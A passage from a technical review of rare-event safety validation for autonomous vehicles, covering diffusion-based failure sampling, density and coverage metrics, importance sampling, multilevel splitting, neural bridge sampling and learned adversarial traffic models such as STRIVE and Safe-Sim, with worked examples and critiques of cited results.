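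DiFS starts with 10,000 samples and sets each threshold at the median robustness. Half of the samples have a positive x₁, and these are exactly the ones with robustness below 3, so the first threshold is about 3. The most dangerous sample typically has a robustness of about 0.5, so the model has to extrapolate beyond its training data when the target robustness is between 0 and 0.5. If every new sample matched its target exactly, the next median would be 1.5.

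This extrapolation saves many rounds. A method that only halved the remaining probability each round would need about 18 rounds to reach the corners, while DiFS took four on average. DiFS took eight when Delecki and colleagues removed the robustness input.

The extrapolation also risks skewing the samples, because DiFS uses the nominal distribution only to draw the first batch and never checks later samples against it. If the model begins to oversample one region of the failure space, its next training set will overrepresent that region too, and nothing in the algorithm corrects the imbalance. Researchers therefore need to measure whether the samples follow the failure distribution.

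A standard Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so the failure probability for this problem is 2 × 0.00135 × 0.00135, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The problem comes from *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), which gives the same figure. Delecki and colleagues print an estimate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ from ten million samples, which is almost ten times too high. It would mean 350 failures in a sample that should contain about 36. An earlier version of their paper, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), has 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the later exponent is probably a misprint.

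### Density and coverage

Delecki and colleagues judged the samples with two scores from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020). Both scores start from a reference set of true failures. The program draws a ball around each true failure, just large enough to reach that failure's k-th nearest neighbour among the other true failures, with k = 5 here.

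- Density counts how many balls each generated sample falls into, averages this over the samples and divides by k. It is high when the samples lie where true failures are common.
- Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated sample. It is high when few kinds of true failure are missing.

A perfect sampler has an expected density of 1 and, with k = 5 and equally large sets, an expected coverage of 0.97.

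The four larger tasks were an inverted pendulum that random torques push over, a car at a HighwayEnv junction that misjudges another car's position and velocity, a lunar lander with errors in its observed position and tilt, and an F-16 autopilot that pulls up to avoid hitting the ground. The comparison methods were adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two Gaussians, to the most dangerous samples. All methods had the same number of simulations. Each cell shows density, coverage and the share of generated samples that failed.

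| Task (number of disturbances) | Failure probability | DiFS | Cross-entropy method | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners (2) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 / 0.98 / 90% | 0.64 / 0.26 / 18% | 0.50 / 0.11 / 87% |
| Pendulum (100) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.87 / 0.90 / 80% | 0.45 / 0.47 / 60% | 0.58 / 0.12 / 34% |
| Junction (96) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.91 / 0.88 / 57% | 0.75 / 0.06 / 88% | 0.37 / 0.05 / 85% |
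| Lunar lander (400) | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.65 / 0.88 / 67% | no failures found | 0.11 / 0.03 / 91% |
| F-16 (1,200) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.89 / 0.98 / 69% | 0.74 / 0.34 / 42% | 0.16 / 0.00 / 41% |

DiFS has the best density and coverage on every task, and its lead in coverage is much larger than the spread between repeats. The comparison is harsh on adaptive stress testing, which tries to find one likely failure rather than imitate the whole distribution. At the junction, both other methods produced failures more reliably than DiFS but covered only about a twentieth of the true failures.

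A second table in the same paper lists DiFS's coverage on the two-corner problem as 0.84, which differs from the main results even though the density and failure rate are the same, so one of the two coverage figures is probably wrong. None of the four larger tasks involved a learned agent.

### What the two scores miss

A sampler can score well on density while missing a failure mode. In the two-corner problem, a sampler that draws perfect failures from the left corner and none from the right would have an expected density of 1 but a coverage of about 0.5. The cross-entropy method's coverage of 0.47 on the pendulum, with almost no variation between repeats, suggests that it found only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall.

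Density can also hide bad samples. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give an example with three samples. Two lie in a crowded region and score 1.5 each. The third is far from all real data and scores 0, yet the average is a perfect 1. Capping each sample's score at 1 lowers the average to 0.67.

Coverage is a poor measure of whether failures are sampled in the right proportions, because one sample in a ball counts as much as fifty. A sampler that drew three-quarters of its failures from the left corner would still have an expected coverage of about 0.93, against 0.97 for a perfect sampler, and its density would be 1. A tester who used those samples to decide which fault to fix first would get the wrong answer. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple checks on many such scores, including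 coverage and density, and found that every score failed many of the checks.

Collecting the reference set is a more practical difficulty. Delecki and colleagues needed 1,000 true failures per task, which they collected by direct sampling. For the lunar lander, this took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. DiFS used 100,000 simulations, in which direct sampling would most likely have found no failures. So a tester can compute density and coverage only for systems that fail often enough to be tested without DiFS, given enough computing time. Even then, a failure mode that accounts for one failure in 1,000 appears about once in the reference set, and missing it lowers coverage by 0.001.

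### Errors in what the car observes

DiFS learns the failures of one starting situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any starting situation at a HighwayEnv junction by also giving the network the initial positions and velocities. The ego vehicle always arrives from the south. Another car arrives from one of four directions and may turn or go straight. The diffusion model generates 23 successive errors in the ego vehicle's observation of that car, each with two components for position and two for velocity.

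Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each direction, which took between 16 and 90 hours. They spent three weeks on a computer cluster collecting true failures for comparison.

| Other car arrives from | Failures per million direct samples | Diffusion: failure rate / density / coverage | Cross-entropy method: failure rate / density / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% / 0.90 / 0.80 | no failures found |
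| North | 757 | 0.5% / 0.96 / 0.90 | 1.3% / 0.67 / 0.48 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.9% / 0.87 / 0.43 | 0.7% / 0.77 / 0.24 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6% / 0.89 / 0.78 | 1.4% / 0.64 / 0.38 |

From the south, the diffusion model produced failures about 150,000 times as often as direct sampling. From the north, the gain was only about sixfold, and the cross-entropy method did better. The rates are low partly because the other car behaves randomly. The same errors may cause a crash in one run and none in the next, so even a perfect sampler would produce some safe runs. The coverage of 0.43 from the west is a more serious shortcoming, because it means that more than half of the true failures had no generated failure nearby.

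The ego vehicle followed a fixed policy, with the Intelligent Driver Model controlling its speed, so this study doesn't test a learned agent either. Its reference failures also include some odd paths caused by how the simulator steers cars after a collision. The diffusion model missed some of these, which unfairly lowered its coverage.

### Following slopes through the simulator

If the failure distribution is a posterior, testers can also use standard Bayesian tools. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the rolling-ball method that got stuck on one peak in Ding and colleagues' cyclist test. The method needs gradients, so they wrote the simulator and the controller in automatically differentiable code, which gives the effect of every disturbance on the outcome.

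The indicator in the failure distribution provides no slope, because it is zero for a near miss and a wide miss alike. They replaced it with a Gaussian penalty, so that the logarithm of the target density is, up to a constant,

log p(x) − Δ²/(2ε),

where Δ is the distance to failure and ε sets how strict the penalty is. With ε = 0.1, a pedestrian who misses the car by half a metre costs 1.25, and one who misses by 2 m costs 20. A smaller ε excludes near misses more firmly but makes the landscape steeper and harder to explore.

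In the pedestrian crossing from Koren and colleagues' work, 78% of the method's samples ended in a collision, compared with 0.05% for direct sampling. For two systems with neural-network controllers, the failure rates were 98% and 0.3% for a pendulum, and 16% and 0.003% for a lunar lander. At the crossing, the method found crashes caused by sensor errors and others in which the pedestrian changed course, sometimes into a car that had already stopped. The two comparison methods found only crashes caused by sensor errors. But computing the slopes was slow, and 30,000 lander samples took 375 minutes, compared with 13 minutes for direct sampling.

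Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer ran 10 to 30 separate chains from different starting points to reach several failure modes. If a chain can't cross from one mode to another, the number of samples in each mode depends on where the chains began, so the proportions can be wrong even when every mode appears. The method also requires a differentiable simulator and controller, which rules out most commercial driving software, whereas DiFS needs only the outcome of each run.

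Khandait and colleagues soften the indicator differently, by multiplying the density by e^(βS), where S is a learned score that should be higher for failures. Suppose one run in 10,000 fails, failures score 1 and all other runs score 0. With β = 10, each failure is weighted about 22,000 times as heavily as any other run, so 69% of the samples are failures. Their diffusion model generates the resulting motion along with the disturbances, so they need the real simulator only to train the score. But if S keeps rising with severity, the samples contain a larger share of the worst failures than the failure distribution does.

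### A commercial truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied DiFS and adaptive stress testing to the planning software of the trucking company Torc Robotics. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while errors distort its perceived position. The commercial planner didn't crash in any of 2,000 runs, so its failure probability is probably below 0.15%. With the same errors, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of runs.

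After 1,000 training runs, DiFS produced nine collisions in 300 runs. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 95% of its runs, but those collisions were much less likely and all followed a similar pattern. In four of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

This is better evidence than the earlier tests gave that DiFS works on serious driving software, although the planner follows a hierarchy of rules and is not a learned agent. The 3% failure rate is far below the 57% to 90% in Delecki and colleagues' tests, where DiFS had at least 50 times as many simulations. Nine collisions are too few to show whether DiFS found the whole range of failures, and nobody has a reference set of failures for this planner.

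### The assumed disturbances

The relative probabilities of failures in every failure distribution come from p(x), which the tester has to choose. The probability of rare failures is very sensitive to that choice. If the standard deviation in the two-corner problem were 1.1 instead of 1, failures would be 5.6 times as common. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and the real distribution can make a system look safer than it is.

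Wang and colleagues set the variance of their noise to 1/0.15 "to ensure a reasonable failure rate", rather than basing it on a real sensor. If the noise is in the same units as the road, the standard deviation of the position error is about 2.6 units, or 65 lane widths. Their results can show that the sampler works, but the failure rates can't be used to estimate how often a real car would fail.

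The usual assumption that errors are independent from one moment to the next matters even more. If 24 successive errors are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that their average exceeds 1 is about one in two million. If the sensor instead has a constant offset for the whole run, drawn from the same Gaussian, the chance is 16%. Delecki and colleagues found that their lunar lander failed mainly because of nearly constant offsets in its observed position and tilt, which are the failures whose probability an independent noise model is most likely to underestimate.

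Warner and colleagues treat p(x) as a specification, so they don't need to measure a real sensor. Their allowed error along the road has a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, which is 2 m at 50 m. They argue that a sensor that meets this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. A sensor could stay within the limit at every moment and still cause more crashes than the simulation predicts if its errors all point the same way for several seconds.

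## How is the probability of failure estimated from rare events?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation. The system crashed in 56% of the staged test cases in which another car turned left across its path. When it drove laps of a simulated test town in traffic, they estimated one crash about every 330 miles. Both figures can be right because the staged tests concentrate on distances and speeds that demand hard braking, and drivers seldom encounter those conditions. The 56% therefore depends heavily on how the testers picked the cases.

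A tester can still estimate the probability of failure on the road from hand-picked tests by reweighting the results, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. If short gaps appear 50 times as often in cut-in tests as on the road, each crash in a short gap should count as 0.02 of a crash.

Importance sampling gives every run such a weight. Let p(x) be the nominal density of a scenario x, as before, and let q(x) be the density from which the tester actually draws, called the proposal. The failure probability is

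P = ∫ 1[x fails] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[x fails] × (p(x)/q(x)) × q(x) dx.

The second integral is an average over draws from q, so the tester can estimate it as

P̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ fails] × w(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The relative standard error is √((M/P² − 1)/N), where M is the average of 1[x fails] × w(x)² over draws from q. This error is small when all failures have similar weights. O'Kelly and colleagues show that the best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every draw from it is a failure with weight P, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because computing its density requires P, but practical methods are designed to approximate it.

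### A normal variable beyond 4

Suppose a single disturbance x follows a standard normal distribution and the agent fails whenever x exceeds 4. The true probability of failure is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Direct sampling would take about 3.2 million runs to reach a relative error of 10%.

Now draw from a normal distribution centred at 4, with the same standard deviation of 1. Half the draws are failures, and the weight is

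w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4x).

A draw at exactly 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and a draw at 5 has a weight of 0.000006. The integral is M = e¹⁶ × Φ(−8) = 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. M/P² is therefore about 5.5, and a 10% error takes (5.5 − 1)/0.01, or about 450 runs. Direct sampling would take 7,000 times as many.

Next, suppose the agent also fails below −4, which doubles the true probability to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Each draw from the same proposal has a 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of landing there. A tester who draws 450 samples will see failures on one side only and report about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the correct value. The standard error will still appear to be 10%.

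| Failure region | Proposal | Typical estimate from 450 draws | Draws needed for a true 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Normal centred at 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ (correct) | 450 |
| Above 4 or below −4 | Normal centred at 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ (half the correct value) | about 10¹⁷ |
| Above 4 or below −4 | Half the draws centred at 4, half at −4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (correct) | 450 |

The estimate in the middle row is unbiased in the mathematical sense. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues, requires q to be positive wherever a failure is possible, and a normal curve meets this condition because it is positive everywhere. About once in 10¹⁵ draws, a sample lands below −4 with a weight of at least 26 billion, which makes up for all the estimates that were too low, but no tester will ever run enough draws to see it. So when a study calls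 its estimate unbiased, readers still need to ask whether the proposal could have reached every failure mode within the actual number of runs.

### The cross-entropy method

A driving scenario has hundreds of dimensions, and nobody knows in advance where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method searches for a good one. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, and the program tunes the parameters in rounds:

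1. Draw scenarios from the current proposal, starting with the nominal distribution, and simulate them.
2. Find the score that separates the most dangerous 10% of runs and use it as an interim threshold. If more than 10% already fail, use the real failure threshold.
3. Weight the runs beyond the threshold by p(x)/q(x) and fit the family to them by maximum likelihood. The result is the next proposal.
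4. Stop when the threshold has reached failure. Draw a fresh set of scenarios from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

For the single tail above 4, with the standard deviation fixed at 1, the centre moves from 0 to 1.76, then to 3.32, and finally to 4.23. Three rounds are enough because each one only has to reach slightly rarer events than the one before.

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to their six-vehicle highway test. Under the learned proposal, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, the cars behind it drove about 20% faster, and dangerous events were 2 to 20 times as common as under direct sampling. The advantage is less clear once the runs used for learning are counted. For the agent without a camera, 100,000 draws at the rarest threshold gave an estimate of 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9 in a million. But finding that proposal had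 already taken 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Direct sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6 in a million.

The method did better on the camera-based agent. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 further draws gave an estimated failure rate of 59 in a million, with a standard error of 18 in a million. At that failure rate, using the same total of 70,000 runs for direct simulation would give a standard error of about 29 in a million.

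O'Kelly and colleagues compared cross-entropy and direct estimates at four thresholds for each of two agents. The cross-entropy estimate was lower than the best direct estimate in seven of the eight comparisons, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds overlap, so the eight results are not independent, and chance could explain them. A proposal distribution that undersampled some failures would produce the same pattern.

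A proposal family with a single peak is especially likely to miss some failure regions, as it would with the cyclists on the left and right of the junction. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses this by fitting the proposal over the noise that goes into a normalizing flow, so that the flow maps more samples to the separate failure regions.

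### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a family of distributions. It breaks a rare probability into a product of common ones. If L₁, L₂ and so on are thresholds of increasing danger, then

P(failure) = P(beyond L₁) × P(beyond L₂ | beyond L₁) × … × P(failure | beyond the last threshold).

In the adaptive version, the program draws N scenarios from the nominal distribution, simulates them and discards, say, the safer half. The score at the cut becomes the first threshold. The program replaces the discarded scenarios with copies of randomly chosen remaining ones and makes small random changes to the copies. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps scenarios beyond the threshold in the proportions they have under the nominal distribution. Then it ranks the scenarios again, makes a new cut and repeats the process.

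For the normal variable, 14 halvings bring the threshold to about 3.84. Of the samples beyond that point, 52% exceed 4, so the estimated probability of exceeding 4 is 0.5¹⁴ × 0.52, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the random changes mixed the samples perfectly, each halving would add 1/N to the squared relative error, for a total of about 15/N, so 1,500 samples per round would give a 10% error. Estimating the probability of a failure a thousand times rarer would take only ten more rounds.

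This takes more computation than 450 well-aimed draws, but the tester doesn't have to know where the failures are. If both tails are failures, the first batch has samples on both sides, and the program can follow both. Corso and colleagues say that splitting handles many dimensions better than the cross-entropy method does. Splitting can still lose a failure mode if few of its samples survive, because the program may not pick any of them to copy.

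*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. OpenPilot uses neural networks to interpret camera images, and more than 4,500 vehicles had it at the time. In each run, OpenPilot drove among five other cars on a highway in the CARLA simulator for up to ten seconds, in varying weather. A run counted as a failure if the minimum time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

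About one run in 10,000 failed. Each run covered roughly 200 m, so that is one failure per 1,250 miles. For the rarest events, splitting had up to ten times less variance than direct sampling with the same number of runs. Direct sampling was better for events more common than one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow on the failures and used it as a proposal distribution. This made the variance about 100 times smaller than direct sampling's, even after counting the computation used for splitting.

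The failures fell into four groups, defined by weather (sun or rain) and difference in speed (low or high). In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly assigned high uncertainty to its estimate of where the car ahead was. The planning software used the average estimate, which had shifted forward, and accelerated into the car. Testing either part alone would have missed this failure.

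The figure of 1,250 miles is not OpenPilot's crash rate on the road. CARLA had no radar model, while most cars with OpenPilot used radar to help detect vehicles. The test also left out the human driver, who is supposed to supervise the system.

### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting uses hard cutoffs, so its samples wander at random until they happen to become more dangerous. Sinha and colleagues (2020) replaced the cutoffs with a gradual penalty, which lets the program follow slopes. Let d(x) be how far a run is from failure, with d = 0 for a failure. Round k uses the unnormalised density

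ρ_k(x) = p(x) × e^(−β_k d(x)).

With β = 0, this is the nominal distribution. As β grows, it approaches the failure distribution. Each round of neural bridge sampling has five steps:

1. Raise β as far as possible while the current samples still overlap well with the new density.
2. Resample the scenarios in proportion to ρ_k/ρ_(k−1), which favours the dangerous ones.
3. Move them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using the slope of the safety score as well as that of the nominal density.
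4. Train a normalizing flow that maps the samples to a standard Gaussian.
5. Estimate how much total probability the penalty has removed.

The last step gives the method its name. Let Z_k be the integral of ρ_k. A tester could estimate Z_k/Z_(k−1) by weighting the old samples alone, but the result is poor if the two densities overlap little. Bridge sampling uses samples from both and compares each set with a density halfway between them, √(ρ_(k−1)ρ_k):

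Z_k/Z_(k−1) = (average of √(ρ_k/ρ_(k−1)) over the old samples) / (average of √(ρ_(k−1)/ρ_k) over the new samples).

The flows also make the ratio more accurate, because they map both sets of samples to nearly the same Gaussian, where the overlap is large. The program stops when enough samples fail. It then multiplies all the ratios by the share of final samples that are failures to estimate the probability of failure.

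Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of runs, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated each estimate ten times. The table shows their mean squared errors converted to typical relative errors. For the two racing agents, the figures include only the scatter between repeats.

| Problem | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Splitting | Bridge sampling without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
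|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The two racers are learned agents that drive from images on a track with no other traffic. Their average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer had a disastrous score about 2.6 times as often as the other. Direct sampling could not detect this difference with this budget. The flows matter most on the hill and the race track. On the hill, where the failures lie in a thin, curved region, splitting did worse than direct sampling.

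Errors of 35% and 48% are still large, and reducing them to 10% would take several times as many runs. The method also needs gradients, which the racing simulator didn't provide, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to estimate them. This was practical with 24 track parameters but would be harder with hundreds.

### Weights over a whole drive

When other cars choose new actions at every moment, the weight of a run is a product over time steps:

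w(x) = Π p(uₜ | sₜ) / q(uₜ | sₜ),

where uₜ is the other cars' action and sₜ the state of traffic. Such products easily get out of hand. If altering the traffic raises the mean square of the weight by 10% at each step, 100 steps raise it by a factor of about 14,000.

TrimFlow, the method in *Flow to Rare Events* (2024), uses a normalizing flow to learn which actions to favour. It replaces the yes-or-no failure indicator with e^(−TTC), where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. This score is 1 at impact and 0.05 when TTC is three seconds. A flow trained with this score gives the exact densities needed to compute the weights. The test scenario was one car following another on a motorway. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the rear car, with braking capped at 4.5 m/s².

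Of the scenarios generated by the flow, 97.5% had a minimum TTC below ten seconds, compared with 4.4% under the nominal distribution. TrimFlow needed 100,000 tests to estimate the collision rate to within 20%, and direct sampling needed 720,000, a reduction of 86.1%. The two estimates, 1.48 and 1.33 in 10,000, agree within that margin. A sevenfold reduction is small for a proposal that produces so many dangerous runs. The researchers attribute this to their simple network, which generated many more collisions but did not raise the probabilities of those collisions enough. The scenario is also very simple, with one car ahead that never changes lane.

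Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) keep the product under control by keeping most of its factors equal to 1. All cars in their traffic normally behave as recorded drivers do, which contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. A neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes an aggressive move only when a crash is possible within about a second. On a two-lane highway, the network was not needed in 99.8% of time steps.

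Training such a network is hard because so few time steps are critical. Dense reinforcement learning removes the other steps from the training data and joins the critical ones together, which links a crash at the end of a run directly to the decisions that led to it. In a side experiment on causing crashes, the network learned when this method removed 99.3% of the steps, but learned nothing when trained on all of them.

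For the rate estimate, the reward comes from the variance formula, so the network earns more reward when the estimate is more precise. Feng and colleagues found that when the network trained on traffic it controlled itself, crashes became more frequent, but the estimate was too low. They therefore used a fixed rule for aggressive moves to collect the training data.

The trained traffic crashed into the agent in 0.32% of 400 m runs, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two rates matched, although the ordinary rate has a standard error of 16% because 234 million runs contained only about 37 crashes. Estimating the rate to within the required 30% took an average of 91,000 runs instead of 190 million. This count excludes training, but the same traffic also worked on a second driving agent, with a similar reduction in runs.

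Feng and colleagues also drove a real car with Autoware on two test tracks, among cars that existed only in its software. On one track, the estimate reached the 30% margin after 156 runs. The normal example would need about 136 draws for the same precision, so the proposal was close to ideal for the crashes it reached. But the margin was calculated from those same runs, so it would not have widened if the proposal had missed part of the tail.

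Liu and colleagues used the same basic idea in 2026, running Autoware.Universe for about 3,500 laps. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, direct sampling would give a 10% error after about 33,000 simulated miles, so rare-event methods are hardly necessary for this agent. The laps also helped find faults. In one roundabout, the software got stuck after replanning its path around a car that was edging in, and its developers fixed the bug.

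The method's weak point is how the program decides which moments are critical. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, multiply the probability of another car's action by the chance that the action causes a crash. They estimate that chance with a model of a human driver in place of the agent. If the agent fails where a human would not, the program may leave the traffic unchanged, and the failure stays as rare as in ordinary traffic. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per lap would then have a 3.4% chance of appearing in 3,500 laps. If it did appear, it would add about 29 times its true probability to the estimate.

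### When the nominal distribution is wrong

Even a perfect sampler reproduces the errors in the tester's model of the scenario distribution, p(x), especially those in its tails. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic traffic or images.

Suppose the disturbance in the normal example really follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, scaled to the same variance. The chance of exceeding 2 is then 2.5%, against 2.3% for the normal curve, so the two would be hard to tell apart from a modest set of recordings. But the chance of exceeding 4 is 56 times as high as under the normal curve. A reported estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ plus or minus 10% would be too low by that factor, and the 10% would not include this error because it covers only sampling error.

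One approach is to adjust the traffic model until it reproduces real crash statistics. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, drivers sometimes fail for a while to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. The program scales the probability of each kind of human error up or down and reruns the simulation until the mix of crash types matches the records. After this adjustment, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

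Fitting the model to crash records is much better than trusting one trained only on uneventful driving. However, the fitting partly explains why the model's totals closely match the recorded ones, so the match is weak evidence for the model. Different combinations of errors could produce the same totals but endanger different agents. Crash records also describe collisions between people, who may brake and yield differently from an automated vehicle.

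Sensitivity analysis measures how much the estimate changes under other plausible models. With importance sampling, the tester can do this without new simulations by keeping the runs and recomputing the weights with a new p(x). If the standard deviation in the normal example is 1.1 instead of 1, the same 450 draws give a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times the original estimate, with an error of 9%. Reweighting doesn't work for the heavy-tailed curve, because its density falls so much more slowly than the proposal's that the weights grow without limit. It also can't account for anything the simulator lacks, such as a kind of vehicle that nobody modelled.

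One example is the hill-climbing car in Sinha and colleagues' table. Other researchers had proved that its neural-network controller always succeeds from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest. With a small random starting speed, the controller failed at a rate of 1.6 in 100,000.

A tester can also calculate a worst case over all distributions close to the nominal one. If the true density is nowhere more than c times p(x), the true failure probability is at most c times the estimate. This bound is useful for a single disturbance and a modest c, but if the model could be 10% too low at each of 50 time steps, c is 1.1⁵⁰, or 117. A tester can instead limit the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. With a limit of 0.001, the worst case for the single tail is 0.00103, or 33 times the estimate. Tighter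 bounds require assumptions about the tail, which has not been measured well.

Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing two versions of the software under the same model. If both versions fail only in short-gap cut-ins, and the model makes these half as common as they really are, both estimates are too low by the same factor and the ranking is still correct. The ranking can be wrong if the versions fail in different conditions. For example, the old version might fail in short gaps, with an estimated probability of 2 in 100,000, and the new one in glare, with an estimated probability of 1 in 100,000. If the model is right about short gaps but makes glare a third as common as it really is, the new version's true probability of failure is 3 in 100,000, so it is more dangerous than the old one.

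## How do learned traffic models produce realistic near misses?

A failure estimate depends on how the cars around the ego vehicle behave, and hand-written rules reproduce little of the variety in human driving. Learned traffic models are neural networks trained on recordings to reproduce that variety. Given a road map and a few seconds of past motion, they generate what every vehicle does next. They mostly produce ordinary traffic, so a tester who wants near misses has to guide them towards dangerous situations.

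### Learning how traffic moves

The simplest training method is behaviour cloning. In each recorded situation sᵢ, the network proposes an action π(sᵢ), such as an acceleration and a steering angle. Training reduces the average difference from the action aᵢ that the human driver took. Rahmani and colleagues write this loss as

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where N is the number of situations and ℓ is usually the squared error. The squared error causes trouble when drivers disagree. If half of them merge ahead of a lorry and half behind it, the best single prediction is the average, which merges into the lorry's side. The vehicles' paths also have to fit together, since two cars can't take the same gap.

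*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) handled both problems with a conditional variational autoencoder. It gives each vehicle a latent vector, a short list of numbers that represents what the vehicle will do. During training, an encoder compresses the recorded future into latent vectors, and a decoder rebuilds the vehicles' paths from them. A third network, the prior, learns which latent vectors are likely given only the map and the past. The loss is the sum of the error in the rebuilt paths, the divergence between encoder and prior, and a penalty for collisions.

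To generate traffic, the program draws latent vectors from the prior and decodes them. At every time step, the decoder passes information between the vehicles, predicts their accelerations and applies a simple model of vehicle motion. The paths are therefore consistent with one another and obey basic physics. The recordings came from nuScenes, a public set of 20-second driving clips. The model used two seconds of past motion to generate the next six.

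Training does little to make a learned traffic model produce dangerous scenes. If one clip in 1,000 contains a near miss, those clips contribute about a thousandth of the training loss. The nuScenes data contain no collisions, and the collision penalty makes the model even less likely to generate them.

### Searching the latent space for a crash

STRIVE, a method by Rempe and colleagues, starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the latent vectors until some vehicle hits the one driven by the planner under test. The planner is a black box, so STRIVE can't compute gradients through it and instead includes a stand-in for the planner in the traffic model. It repeatedly tunes the stand-in to match the planner's real path and uses the stand-in's gradients to bring the other vehicles closer.

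STRIVE weights each vehicle and moment by e^(−distance to the planner), scaled so that the weights sum to 1, rather than picking the attacker in advance. If one car comes within 2 m of the planner and another within 5 m, the weights are about 95% and 5%, so the search concentrates on the first car. Other terms in the objective keep the latent vectors likely under the prior and close to the recorded scene. For each vehicle, STRIVE multiplies these realism terms by one minus its attack weight, or 0.05 for the nearer car, so they constrain the attacker's behaviour least. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the terms this way because attackers rarely hit the planner when the prior applied in full.

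One study started from 1,200 recorded sequences and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to yield a useful collision. A rule-based planner collided in 1.2% of these scenes as recorded and in 27.4% after an optimisation altered the traffic to cause a collision. A second optimisation found a path that would have avoided the crash in 86.8% of cases.

STRIVE's learned traffic model made its attacks more plausible. In a test on recorded ego paths, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that directly changed one chosen car's accelerations. The attacker's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with the direct search. STRIVE's crashes were also more often avoidable (83.5% compared with 73.4%). STRIVE took six to seven minutes to generate a ten-vehicle scene.

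### Guiding a diffusion model

STRIVE fixes the other vehicles' paths for the whole scene. *Safe-Sim*, by Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, uses a diffusion model and has every vehicle replan twice a second, so the attacker can respond to what the ego vehicle does.

At each denoising step, the model predicts a clean path τ̂ for a vehicle. The program then shifts it slightly down the slope of a cost J:

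τ̃ = τ̂ − αΣ∇J(τ̂),

where α sets the strength and Σ is the noise variance at that step. For the attacker, the cost falls as it gets closer to the ego vehicle and as the time to collision shrinks. Further terms penalise leaving the route and hitting other traffic, and ordinary vehicles get only those. The next denoising step pulls the path back towards recorded driving, so the result is a compromise between the two.

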